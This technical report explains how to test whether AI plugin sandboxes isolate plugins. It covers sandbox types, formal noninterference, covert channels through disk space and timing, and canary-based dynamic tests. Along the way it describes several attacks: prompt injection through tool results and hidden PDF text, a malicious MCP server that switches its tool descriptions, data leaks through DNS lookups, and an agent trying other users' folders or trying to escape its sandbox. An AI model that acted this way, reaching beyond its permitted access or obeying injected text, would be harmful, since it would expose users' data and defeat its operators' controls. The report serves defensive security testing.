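# Isolation testing of AI plugin sandboxes: dynamic tests, interface assessments and the evidence they give

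## AI plugins, their sandboxes, and the step from passed tests to isolation

An AI plugin is code or a service that a language model can call through another program. A model by itself only produces text, but with a plugin that text can start a database search, book a flight or run a calculation. Many plugins come from outside developers and handle private data, so the companies that offer them often run the code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can read, change and contact. Isolation testing checks whether those limits hold. Testers run small hostile programs inside the sandbox and look for effects outside it (dynamic testing), and they examine each call that crosses the sandbox's boundary (API boundary assessment). If nothing gets out, the usual conclusion is that the sandbox isolates the plugin. The test results alone are not enough to support that conclusion,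 and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in what else is needed.

### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP servers and skills

The word "plugin" spread in March 2023, when OpenAI announced a first set for its chatbot in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). A third-party plugin then consisted of a web service and a short file that described it in terms the model could read. Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram built some of the first. OpenAI hosted two itself, a web browser that could only fetch pages and a code interpreter that ran Python written by the model. The interpreter ran in a firewalled sandbox with resource limits, temporary disk space and no internet access. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had already found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection (smuggling instructions to the model), send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received.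 According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum, users could no longer start new conversations with plugins from 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April.

The name "plugin" has since come back with a broader meaning. According to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, a plugin in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex is a package that can hold skills, an MCP server and hooks (commands that run at set points in a session). Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder with a file of written instructions and, often, scripts for the model to run. An MCP server is a program that offers tools under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls it the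 de facto standard for connecting AI services. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A common package format, Agent Plugins 1.0, followed in August 2026. Kirschner (2026) presented it in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*. The format lets one package of skills and MCP settings load in several products, including VS Code, Cursor and Codex, but leaves permissions, approval prompts and sandboxing to each product. The same plugin can therefore run in a strict sandbox in one product and without a sandbox in another, so a test result from the first is weak evidence about the second.

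### One call, step by step

For example, an assistant at a small firm might serve two users, Ana and Ben. It has an invoice plugin and a calendar plugin, both MCP servers. The invoice plugin is allowed to read one folder per user, contact one billing service and return text. The calendar plugin reads and edits the appointments of whoever is asking. Ana wants to know whether a customer has paid invoice 114.

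The program in the middle is the host, which runs the model's session, passes calls to plugins and returns their results. (Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, use "harness" for the whole layer of software around a model, memory and control logic included.) Following the message flow in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), Ana's question goes through these steps:

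1. The host gets a list of tools from each server, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each tool, and gives the list to the model.
2. The model reads Ana's question and produces a structured request: the invoice tool, number 114.
3. The host decides whether to carry the request out. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse.
4. The host sends the call to the invoice server.
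5. The plugin runs. It reads Ana's folder and contacts the billing service, either directly or through host calls, which are requests that sandboxed code makes to the host.
6. The plugin returns text. The host adds it to what the model reads next, and the model writes an answer or calls another tool.

The model and the plugin never communicate directly. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and it makes the host responsible for enforcing this. A particular host may not do so, and the NSA warns that servers with no connection to each other can still receive information that the client side shares too freely. Step 6 also creates a risk that no sandbox around the plugin can remove, because the invoice plugin's text is now in the same context the model will use to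 write its next call to the calendar.

Ana's and Ben's data can also mix when a server keeps information between calls. Since July 2026 the protocol has had no sessions, so each request is independent. A server that needs to keep data between calls returns a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back later. Model Context Protocol advises servers that authenticate their callers to check on every call that the caller is authorised to use the handle. If the invoice plugin skips that check, anyone who obtains Ben's handle can get his invoices.

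Skills and code interpreters involve fewer steps. The model reads a skill's instructions into its context and runs the skill's scripts in whatever environment the host provides for code. A code interpreter has little or no plugin code until the model writes it.

### Kinds of sandbox

Engineers can confine code in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the code still shares with everything else on the machine.

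A language-level sandbox relies on the interpreter that runs the plugin to withhold the functions that open files or network connections. The plugin's code shares a process, an interpreter and an operating system with trusted code, so a single overlooked object that leads back to a powerful function may be enough for the plugin to escape the sandbox.

WebAssembly is a low-level instruction format that compilers for many languages can produce. A WebAssembly module gets its own block of memory and can reach anything outside it only through functions that the host program provides. The module normally runs in the same process as its runtime. How well it is confined depends on that runtime and on the functions provided.

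A container is a group of ordinary processes with a private view of files, network and other processes. All containers on a machine normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls hardware, memory and files. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI red team groups containers with macOS Seatbelt, Windows AppContainer and Linux Bubblewrap, all of which leave the kernel exposed to the code inside. This exposure matters more for AI agents than for most software because agents run arbitrary code by design.

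gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the plugin and the real one. The second kernel handles the plugin's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and makes a narrower set of its own. The real kernel is still there underneath, with a smaller opening. NVIDIA prefers this to plain sharing but considers its guarantees different from those of full virtualisation and potentially weaker.

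A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. It shares the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones), the code that imitates disks and network cards, and the processor with its caches.

The shared part tends to shrink from the first of these to the last, but none of them determines what the plugin may read or contact. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, classifies isolation for the institute's own tests of AI agents along three axes: which tools the model has, how well the sandbox protects the machine, and what network traffic is allowed. The choice between a container and a microVM mostly affects the second axis. An invoice plugin in a microVM could still send Ben's invoices anywhere if the microVM had both users' folders attached and an open internet connection.

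Parts of a plugin can run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA observes that many products sandbox only shell commands, while hooks, skill scripts and the commands that start local MCP servers often run outside it. Red Hat (2026), writing about plug-ins for the coding agent Claude Code, found that every component runs without a sandbox and inherits all of the user's permissions. A remote MCP server runs on somebody else's machine, so the user's sandbox cannot restrict it, and the user's side controls only what the host sends and what the host does with the reply.

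### Where hostile behaviour comes from

The most obvious adversary is a malicious plugin author. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to the same client as a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then switched after its second use to one that steered the client into exposing the user's messages. Such an author controls all of the plugin's code and can make it behave well for as long as someone appears to be checking.

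A plugin written in good faith can do the same damage if somebody gives it hostile input. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) defines indirect prompt injection as an attack in which the attacker hides instructions in outside data that the model will process, and the user has done nothing wrong. The paper cites EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which an email with engineered text could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. A supplier could try this on Ana's firm by putting a sentence addressed to the model in the small print of a PDF invoice. The supplier could also send a malformed file that exploits a bug in the plugin's PDF reader, an older kind of attack that sandboxes handle much better. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells plugin developers to expect prompt injection and malicious input.

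The agent itself can also threaten isolation, even when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to reconcile her accounts, one invoice is missing, and the agent tries other folders until something opens. The sandbox then has to contain code written on the spot by an agent that can read the error messages and try again. UK AISI named accidental damage as its main current concern with agents, though it also runs evaluations that test whether an agent can escape and is researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their sandboxes. Incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 have since made that research more relevant in practice.

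These opponents call for different tests. The author can plant anything in the plugin but may never see the sandbox's settings. The supplier controls only one document. The agent has whatever access its task requires and can make repeated attempts.

### Reading the plugin, running probes, checking the calls

Static review means reading a plugin without running it. For skills from less trusted sources, Anthropic recommends reading every bundled file, with particular attention to code dependencies and anything that points to outside network addresses. Static review can find code that a test is unlikely to trigger, such as code that waits for a certain date. It works less well on plugins with many parts. Red Hat describes chains in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script and the script reaches an MCP server, although the user agreed only to an installation. Reviewers also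 have nothing to read when the code sits on a remote server or the model has not yet written it.

In a dynamic isolation test, the tester runs a probe inside the sandbox and observes what happens. A probe is a small program or request that attempts one forbidden action. For the invoice plugin, one probe might try to open Ben's folder during Ana's session. The tester decides whether the test passed using an oracle, which is a rule together with the observation it depends on. The plugin's own code hardly matters because the test is of the sandbox, and a good result should hold for any code that later runs inside it, including code nobody has reviewed.

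API boundary assessment examines the calls that the sandbox deliberately allows. Suppose the invoice plugin cannot open files itself and has to request them from the host by name. The probe for Ben's folder fails, as it should. But even with the sandbox working correctly, the plugin may well get Ben's file by requesting it through the host call, because the host has access to both folders and nobody wrote a check to prevent this. An assessor therefore lists every call across the boundary and establishes who may make it, with which arguments, on whose authority, and what comes back. Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but the NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely. Replies need the same scrutiny as requests. In the British toolkit, the controlling program sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in, and UK AISI acknowledges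 that a future agent might use injection attacks to try to reach that program's code.

Neither kind of check can replace the other. NVIDIA points out that a host can inspect a tool call and its arguments before the call starts, but once the tool launches another process, the host can no longer see or control what happens. Only operating-system restrictions, which the probes test, still apply at that point.

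### The argument from passed tests to isolation

Suppose the firm's engineers test the invoice plugin's sandbox. During a session of Ana's they run three probes, which try to read Ben's folder, to contact an address other than the billing service, and to write a file. All three fail. The engineers report that the sandbox isolates the plugin. For that to follow, they need five premises:

1. The claim they tested is the one that matters.
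2. The tests would have shown an escape if there had been one.
3. The tests covered every route.
4. The tests tried as hard as a real attacker would.
5. The sandbox they tested is the one in use.

Any of these can be false even when the probes find no problems. For instance, the engineers tested access to files, but Ben presumably wants Ana to learn nothing about his customers. If one running copy of the plugin serves both users and keeps the last customer's name in memory, Ana may see that name without the plugin opening any file. An exact definition of isolation has to state who must not learn or affect what, and the three probes did not include such a statement.

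The second premise is about whether the tests themselves work. The probe for the outside address reports that it got no connection, which could mean that the sandbox blocked it. But the probe would report the same if the server at that address were down, or if the test environment lacked the program that the probe uses to connect.

Some routes are easy to overlook. A sandbox may block every direct connection but still let the plugin look up internet names, and a name lookup can carry data out, so NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated trusted servers. The text a plugin returns is also a route. If the invoice plugin's answer contains an instruction and the model follows it, the calendar plugin may send a stranger an invitation containing Ana's totals, even though the invoice plugin only returned text, which it was allowed to do.

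Three probes take perhaps an afternoon. A criminal who expects to make money from the firm's invoices might spend weeks, and an agent could run through thousands of variations overnight. How much testing is enough depends on which attacker the firm is worried about, and the engineers did not name one in their report.

The fifth premise tends to fail for ordinary reasons. For example, the test environment may have had only the two users' folders attached, while someone attached the whole shared drive in production for convenience. A new version of the plugin may also start a helper process outside the sandbox. Red Hat notes that a user who reinstalls a Claude Code plug-in gets whatever is on the developer's default branch at that moment, with no fixed version and no check on the contents.

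A failed test is much easier to interpret than a clean run. If a probe had opened Ben's folder, that one observation would have refuted the claim, even if the engineers had left out many routes and made little effort. They would only need to rule out a false alarm and check that the sandbox in use has the same flaw. A clean run supports the claim only if all five premises hold, and extra work on one does not make up for a gap in another. For example, ten thousand more attempts on Ben's folder would not test name lookups. The engineers also cannot establish all five premises equally well. They can fix the first by deciding what they want to protect before they write any probe. They can check the second quite thoroughly by deliberately making the forbidden action possible and seeing whether the test detects it. They can probably never fully establish the third and fourth, and the fifth can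 stop being true after the next update.

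## What it means for a plugin to be isolated

The engineers at Ana's firm never defined "isolates", so nobody can tell yet whether their three probes were the right ones. A workable definition is that the plugin must not obtain information it should not have (confidentiality), change what it should not change (integrity), or stop others from working (availability). Confidentiality is the hardest of these to state exactly and has the longest history.

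### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. System designers already knew how to keep such a program away from the customer's other files. But the program also needed some data to do its job, and it could pass that data on to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem and noted that the victim would rarely find out, because a leak, unlike a faulty calculation, generally leaves no evidence.

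Lampson's examples of leaks still apply to plugins. The program can remember the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or hide the data in the bill for its services, since the owner has to get a copy. It can also vary how hard it works the machine, so that a second program can read a message from the slowdowns. Lampson used "covert channel" only for routes like the slowdowns, which nobody intended for communication. The US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for secure computers use the term more broadly, as this report does. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which belongs to those criteria, defines it as any channel through which a program can pass information against the security policy.

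The safest rule would be that a confined program keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program. Lampson considered this impractical, and under it the invoice plugin could not request a file from the host. Lampson's workable version lets a confined program call other programs if they are either confined too or trusted not to leak. A plugin's isolation therefore depends on a list of trusted programs, which for the invoice plugin includes at least the host and the billing service.

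### Comparing two runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave an exact definition, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. They compare the second group's output after a sequence of commands with its output after the same sequence with the first group's commands removed. The property holds if the two outputs are the same for every sequence.

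For a plugin, it is easier to change the secret than to delete commands. Let h be Ben's invoices and p anything that the plugin in Ana's session might do. Let run(p, h) be everything that happens when the host runs p while Ben's invoices are h, and let Obs be the part of it that Ana's plugin can observe. The plugin learns nothing about Ben's invoices if, for every behaviour p and every two sets of invoices h and h′,

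Obs(run(p, h)) = Obs(run(p, h′))

Everything else must stay the same in both runs, including Ana's question, her folder and the state of the billing service.

Suppose in the first run Ben has forty invoices, one of them to a customer called Harlow. For the second run, the engineers return the machine to its starting state and give Ben twelve invoices, none of them to Harlow. Ana asks about invoice 114 both times. The engineers then compare everything that reached her plugin: file contents, listings, results of host calls, error messages, network replies, free disk space and the time each step took. Everything matches except the response to the plugin's request for harlow.pdf in Ben's folder, which is "permission denied" in the first run and "no such file" in the second. The sandbox refused access both times, but the first error message reveals that Harlow is Ben's customer. With a list of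 likely names, the plugin could find many of Ben's other customers.

Neither run alone reveals the leak, because either error message would be a proper reply. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, contrast this with rules such as "never write to the network after reading a file", where a single log can show a violation. Under noninterference, whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system can produce. According to *Hypercontracts* (2021), refuting noninterference takes at least two runs that begin with the same unprivileged data and end with different unprivileged data, so even a complete log of one session is not enough. Two matching runs do not prove isolation, because the formula covers every behaviour and every pair of secrets.

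A tester who plants a random string in Ben's folder and then finds it in Ana's answer can skip the second run only because its result is obvious. If the string had not been in Ben's folder, the plugin could not have produced it.

Two runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to Ben, for instance because the model worded its request differently. The engineers then have to compare how often each observation occurs over many runs, not just which observations are possible. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so comparing the possible outputs doesn't reveal the leak. But if the three choices are equally likely, the output matches the secret two times out of three.

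The definition can still apply to language models despite this randomness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a form of noninterference for every agent program written in its small programming language, with the language model as one component of the program.

### Integrity and availability

For integrity, the comparison runs the other way. The engineers hold Ben's data fixed, change what the plugin does, and look at what Ben sees. If View is everything Ben can observe, then for every two plugin behaviours p and p′,

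View(run(p, h)) = View(run(p′, h))

One of the two behaviours can be doing nothing, which is equivalent to deleting the plugin's commands, as in Goguen and Meseguer's definition. If the invoice plugin answers Ana's question in one run and tries to delete Ben's appointments in the other, Ben's calendar should look the same after both.

Covert channels can violate integrity too. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, gives the example of an untrusted accounts program that prints payees' names on signed cheques. If the program contains hostile code, a user with no authority over payments can signal to it through a covert channel and decide who gets paid.

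Availability means that Ben gets service in time. Strictly, the integrity formula already covers this if Ben can see a clock, because any delay is then a difference he can observe. But a claim that forbids any delay would be useless, so it is more practical to set a limit, such as two seconds for a calendar request whatever the invoice plugin does. The claim also has to specify whether the limit applies within each run or across all runs. Clarkson and Schneider distinguish a mean response time under one second in each run from the same mean taken over all runs. A few very slow runs violate the first requirement but may hardly affect the second, even if Ben is using the system during one of them.

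### Access control, prompts, least privilege and limits

Four common protections resemble isolation, and each can work perfectly while isolation fails.

Access control decides who may perform which operation on which object. In the Harlow case it worked correctly, but the plugin still obtained a customer's name. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objected to defining security as access control because that definition describes a mechanism and gives no guidance where the mechanism is inadequate. Noninterference defines the security goal without specifying how to achieve it.

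Permission prompts let the user decide whether to allow a plugin's request. Suppose Ana approves the plugin's request to save a monthly report in a folder that she shares with Ben. The plugin writes only that file, but includes Ana's bank details in it. Ben can read them even though the prompt worked. Gligor argues more generally that an operating system cannot determine whether a program acting for a user is releasing information in a way the user would accept.

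Under least privilege, a program gets only the access that its task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to a server. The agent cannot do the task without the key, but access control does not stop it from sending the key somewhere else. The owner wants to let the agent send the key only to that server.

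Resource limits restrict how much a program may use. A limit of ten megabytes of outgoing traffic a day would still let a program send out Ben's whole customer list. Limits can also add up to more than the machine has. If Ana's and Ben's copies of the plugin may each use eight gigabytes of a ten-gigabyte disk, Ana's copy can stay within its limit and still leave Ben's short of space.

All four still make isolation easier to achieve. Least privilege probably helps most, because a plugin cannot leak data that it never had.

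### A full disk, a slow reply and a free-text field

The shared disk is also a leak. The invoice plugin's developer has code running in both sessions, and the copy in Ben's session is allowed to read Ben's invoices. If that copy fills the last free space, Ana's copy gets a "disk full" error when it tries to save a file. If it frees the space, the save succeeds. Each attempt can therefore carry one bit from Ben's session to Ana's, although neither copy opens the other's files.

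Gligor calculated that a similar channel on Secure Xenix, an operating system of the time, could carry 47.63 bits per second. The shared resource there was a table of files in use. A random sixteen-digit number holds about 53 bits, so sending one would take just over a second. Giving each user a separate disk allocation closes the channel but wastes any space a user leaves empty. The alternative is to delay the error message, which slows the channel and has little effect on normal use because such errors are rare.

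Response times are harder to deal with. If Ben's large report slows Ana's request from 200 to 350 milliseconds, the delay reveals to her plugin that somebody is busy. Most firms would accept that, but somebody could also cause the same slowdown deliberately to send a message. Noise from other programs does not prevent this. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the information through however small the effect on performance, though perhaps very slowly.

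One response is to stop the plugin from observing the clock. Cloudflare's Workers service runs code from many customers on shared machines, and according to Cloudflare's *Security model*, the time a program can read does not advance while its code executes. A program with network access may still be able to get the time from elsewhere. Goguen and Meseguer's model leaves out whatever users learn outside the system. An engineer who takes Obs to mean "what the sandbox shows the plugin" makes the same omission, with worse consequences.

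When a plugin may send free text to one approved site, the two-run formula fails by design for Ana's data and the billing service, because the service has to learn which invoice Ana is asking about. The policy therefore needs a permitted flow, a named exception that lets certain information pass from one party to another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established forms of exception. Declassification releases specified sensitive data, and endorsement lets a program treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, such as entering the amount from a supplier's PDF in Ana's accounts.

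Rushby showed that exceptions of this kind do not fit into plain noninterference. His example is a device that encrypts the body of each message but has to leave the address readable. A formula that forbids all influence from the private side on the network would forbid the device itself. A later version of noninterference, by Haigh and Young, permits the influence if it passes through the encryption unit or the bypass for addresses. It does not settle what those two components may let through, which is the important question for the billing service. A free-text field of 200 ordinary characters can carry about 1,300 bits per request. The statement "Ana's data goes only to the billing service" could be true even if the service receives her entire folder. If the plugin's author has an account there that can read the messages, the author can read her data too.

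The engineers can reduce the permitted flow. A six-digit invoice number carries at most 20 bits, although the number and timing of requests can add more. Lampson made a similar point about the bill, which can still leak a few bits or tens of bits when its form is restricted. To eliminate the leak, the customer has to determine what goes into the bill. The equivalent in the example is for the host to take the number from Ana's question and write the request itself. Even without that step, if nothing that reaches Ana's plugin depends on Ben's invoices, no text the plugin writes can depend on them either.

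### Why exact isolation fails on a shared machine

If the two-run formula includes timing, it is false for practically every sandbox that shares a machine. Gligor concluded that covert channels appear in any system whose programs share processors, memory or other hardware, however its designers specify the operating system. Moskowitz and Kang hypothesised that many practical high-assurance systems can never be completely free of covert channels. A critic could fairly question the use of a definition that almost nothing satisfies.

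One reply is to limit how fast information can leak, which Lampson suggested as a less demanding alternative to full enforcement. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classed more than 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many terminals at the time, as high and less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommended being able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. Gligor reports that one technique, which blurs the clocks that programs can read, reduced performance by only 5 to 6 per cent on a VAX computer.

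But a short secret can leak quickly even at a low rate. At the "acceptable" rate of one bit per second, the sixteen-digit number gets out in under a minute. Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity alone does not measure the danger and proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside it.

The leak rate is also hard to establish. At Cloudflare, tens of thousands of customers' programs can share one operating-system process. An earlier attack based on Spectre, a weakness in how processors execute instructions ahead of time, leaked 120 bits per hour, or one bit every thirty seconds, which is below even the guideline's audit threshold. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen then reached up to 12 bits per second with 99 per cent accuracy on the production service, between programs that they controlled. Cloudflare has since mitigated the attack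 and found no sign that anyone had used it. The new attack was 360 times faster, so the earlier figure was the rate of the best attack at the time, not an upper limit. A claim that relies on a capacity limit needs an argument for why no attack could go faster.

The other reply is to state openly that the sandbox does not cover such channels. gVisor's *Security Model* states that gVisor generally does not protect against hardware side channels (leaks through effects such as timing) and relies on the host system for that protection. gVisor also relies on the host to defend against resource exhaustion. Stating these limits tells users what protection they must get elsewhere, but the channel stays open. For Ana's firm, with two colleagues on one machine, excluding processor timing seems reasonable. A platform that runs code from strangers side by side should either measure the channel and justify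 a limit or give sensitive customers separate hardware.

The exact formula is still useful whichever answer is given, because the engineers must state which differences they tolerate. Any other difference counts as a failure.

### Five fields of an isolation claim

Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy as a set of noninterference assertions. They start with users' needs and regard only the last step, checking a model of the system against the policy, as purely mathematical. At Ana's firm, the need might be that colleagues must not see or disturb each other's work. To make this testable, the engineers ask whether each plugin could learn, change or delay each thing a colleague cares about, and write a claim for each answer that matters.

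Each claim has five fields, which match parts of the formula. The subject is the code under suspicion. The protected thing is the secret h or, for integrity and availability, whatever must stay the same for Ben. The routes define which observations count, and list permitted flows and exclusions by name. The attacker defines which behaviours p the claim must withstand, because most firms cannot support a formula that covers "every p". The configuration defines what "run" means, including versions and attached folders.

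| Field | A. Confidentiality | B. Integrity | C. Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Invoice plugin in Ana's session | Invoice plugin in Ana's session | Invoice plugin in Ana's session |
| Protected thing | Contents, names and number of Ben's invoices | Ben's invoices and appointments | Ben's calendar requests: 99 in 100 answered within two seconds in any one-hour run |
| Routes | Files, leftover memory, host calls, error messages, disk space, network replies; processor timing excluded | File writes, host calls, direct connections to the calendar server; influence through the model's context excluded | Processor time, memory, disk space, open files, network |
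| Attacker | The plugin's author, with code in both users' sessions | A supplier who controls one PDF | An agent that retries failed calls for an hour |
| Configuration | Plugin 2.3, host 5.1; one microVM per user with only that user's folder; network access to the billing service only | Same as A | Same as A, with both microVMs on one four-core server and half of its memory and disk reserved for each |

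The exclusion in claim B leaves a real gap, and the firm needs a separate claim for instructions hidden in the supplier's PDF.

The three original probes cover rather little of this table. The attempt to open Ben's folder tests one route of claim A. The attempt to write a file tests claim B only if the file was Ben's. The attempt to contact an outside address mainly tests whether Ana's own invoices are protected. None of the three claims covers those invoices, so the engineers need another claim that includes the billing service as a permitted flow. None of the probes tests claim C.

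## How a dynamic isolation test is built

The engineers' probe tried to reach an outside address and reported no connection. A working sandbox would produce that result, but so would a server that is down or a probe that crashed before trying to connect. The second premise, that the tests would have shown an escape if there had been one, depends on telling these cases apart. Test suites are often too weak to do this. Naeem and Henry (2026), in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, cite a study of 429 bugs in container runtimes, the programs that set up and start containers. Existing tests had missed 79 per cent of the bugs because they lacked a way to exercise the faulty code, an oracle to detect the fault, or an effective test case.

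### One test, from set-up to clean-up

The engineers write claim D, that the invoice plugin cannot contact any address except the billing service, because claims A to C don't cover this. Claim D has the same subject, attacker and configuration as claim A. The protected thing is Ana's invoices. The routes are direct connections and name lookups, and the billing service is a permitted flow. They exclude whatever the billing service does with the data afterwards and whatever the plugin's text leads the model to do.

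The testers start a fresh sandbox from the production settings and fill Ana's folder with invented invoices. Outside the sandbox they run their own server, the listener, which records everything that reaches it. They also register a spare domain name and run its name server, which lets them log every lookup of that name. Then they generate canaries, one long random string for each attempt the probe will make. Nobody else would produce such a string, so one that appears in the listener's records came from this probe. Because each attempt has its own canary, the string also identifies the route it took.

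The engineers next run a positive control, in which they deliberately allow the forbidden action. They add the listener to the permitted addresses and run the probe. If the canary arrives, the probe works in this sandbox, the listener is up and its log is recording. If it doesn't, the test can't detect anything yet. The control should differ from the real run only in that permission. It should also run in the sandbox, even though a laptop would be easier, because a probe that works on the laptop may fail in the sandbox when a software library is missing, not because the sandbox blocked it. Name lookups need their own control because they take a different route.

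The engineers then withdraw the permission and run the actual test, with the probe under the plugin's user account and with the plugin's rights. This is easy to get wrong, because testers tend to have more rights than attackers do. Chronos, the tool that Naeem and Henry built, reads the attacking program's rights from the operating system before letting it act, and a mismatch makes the run invalid. The probe tries to reach the listener by IP address and by hostname, over both IPv4 and IPv6, and looks up a hostname that contains a canary. It records when each attempt started, which error came back and whether the probe reached its last line. The probe must also succeed in fetching an invoice from the billing service, because a sandbox with a broken network would stop every forbidden connection too.

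The probe's record describes only what happened inside the sandbox, so the engineers also read the records of the listener and the name server, and a capture of the traffic that left the sandbox. They keep watching for some minutes after the probe finishes, in case something queued a message for later. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for containers that run in a protected area of the processor. One half of the test tool runs inside the container and the other on the host machine, and either half can send an input while the other monitors the response. The tool has to filter out the activity of unrelated programs on the machine. In the invoice test, the canaries make this filtering easy.

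The test can fail, pass or be indeterminate. It fails if a canary turns up outside the sandbox, whatever the probe or the sandbox's own log recorded. It passes only if the control worked both before and after the real run, the probe made every attempt and finished, the billing service answered, and no canary arrived. Any other result is indeterminate. Naeem and Henry apply the same rule to security fixes. Chronos labels a program "fixed" only on positive evidence, and treats a run with missing or contradictory evidence as indeterminate. In an automatic build, it gives an indeterminate run its own exit code so that scripts can distinguish it from a pass.

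To clean up, the engineers destroy the sandbox, delete the canaries, stop the listener and compare the settings with the production ones. The comparison matters most, because a permission left over from the positive control would be a real vulnerability.

One listener is still a small sample of "any address", since the older addressing system alone has about four billion addresses. Engineers can't try them all, so they put a listener in each kind of place that the network rules might treat differently: the public internet, the office network, the host machine, a neighbouring sandbox, and a stand-in for the internal service from which cloud machines fetch their credentials. *KEP-1611*, a design proposal for Kubernetes, the system that many firms use to run containers across machines, takes this idea further. It replaces a suite of 25 network tests, which took between 30 minutes and an hour,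 with a "reachability matrix". This is a table with a row and a column for every program and an expected result in each cell, so it also covers connections that nobody thought to forbid. Nine programs give 81 cells.

### Seven families of probes

The same steps work for other routes, with a different forbidden action and a different place to look for the effect. The table uses Ana's firm as the example. Each test in the table passes only if the positive control also works.

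| Family | What the probe attempts | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Files | To list, read or change Ben's folder, the host's settings and anything else outside Ana's folder | No canary from a protected file appears in the sandbox, and the protected files are unchanged when checked from the host |
| Processes | To list, stop or read the memory of programs outside the sandbox, or to gain administrator rights | A target program started for the test keeps running undisturbed, and the canary in its memory stays there |
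| Network and name lookup | To reach a listener in each kind of place, or to send a canary inside a lookup | No canary reaches a listener or name server, and the billing service still answers |
| Credentials | To find keys in environment variables, settings files and the cloud's credential service | The probe finds no planted key, and nobody uses one |
| Resource exhaustion | To use up processor time, memory, disk space or open files | Ben's calendar requests stay within the limit in claim C throughout |
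| Other plugins | To change the calendar plugin's files, memory or replies | The calendar plugin behaves as it does when the probe is absent |
| Traces for the next session | To leave a canary in a file, a cache or memory, or to leave a program running | A new session for Ben contains no canary and no surviving program |

Host calls are missing from the table because each call needs tests of its own arguments and permissions.

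The resource family needs the most care over where to measure. If the probe tries to use all the memory and the operating system stops it at its limit, the test shows that the limit works, but claim C is about how long Ben waits. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (Anjali and Swift, 2025) points out that programs on one machine also interfere with each other through data structures they share inside the kernel. The invoice plugin could therefore stay within every limit and still delay Ben's requests. To test claim C, the engineers have to send calendar requests from Ben's side during the attack and time the answers.

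To check whether one session leaves traces that another can read, a test must run two sessions in order, the first to leave the traces and the second to look for them. A suite that starts every session from a clean sandbox can't detect this weakness. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, report that earlier researchers found it in the sandbox of OpenAI's GPTs, where files a user uploaded in one session were accessible in another.

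### SandboxEval, SandboxBench and FDE-Bench

Rabin and colleagues wrote a suite of 51 tests by hand in Python for Linux systems that run code from language models. Nineteen check what information the code can obtain about the system (ten), directories (six) and file details such as ownership (three). Another 17 try to change how files are arranged (seven), what they contain (six) or who may use them (four). Eight try to communicate with the outside, for example by email or cloud storage. The last seven attempt dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down.

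Many of the information tests succeed even in a good sandbox, because code often needs to know the time zone or how much memory it has. Their results are more useful as an inventory that the operator goes through to check whether the code needs each item.

Rabin and colleagues ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code under gVisor with an ordinary user account, resource limits and a network policy that blocks everything except a few internal addresses. All eight communication tests and all seven dangerous operations returned "Denied". The code could write only to two directories, one for temporary files and one with information about its own processes. But it could also read the environment variables, which included keys, network addresses and hashes. An attacker needs no skill to read these. This was the most useful result, and it prompted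 a review of which variables the container needed.

A "Denied" result doesn't always show that the sandbox blocked an action. A test gets this status if it meets a permission error or just doesn't return the expected result, so a probe that crashed could count as denied. Rabin and colleagues also replaced risky actions with harmless substitutes. For example, they checked for permission to write to a file instead of changing it, and used a blocked network to represent several kinds of failed connection. They acknowledge that these substitutes indicate risk but don't establish what the real action would do. They also ran the communication tests on an ordinary research laptop, where all of them succeeded. This partial positive control shows that the test code and the outside servers worked, but not that Dyff's container held everything the tests needed. Opening one address on Dyff and repeating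 the test would have settled that. The suite also doesn't test isolation from other plugins or check for traces left to a later session, so a plugin host would have to add both tests.

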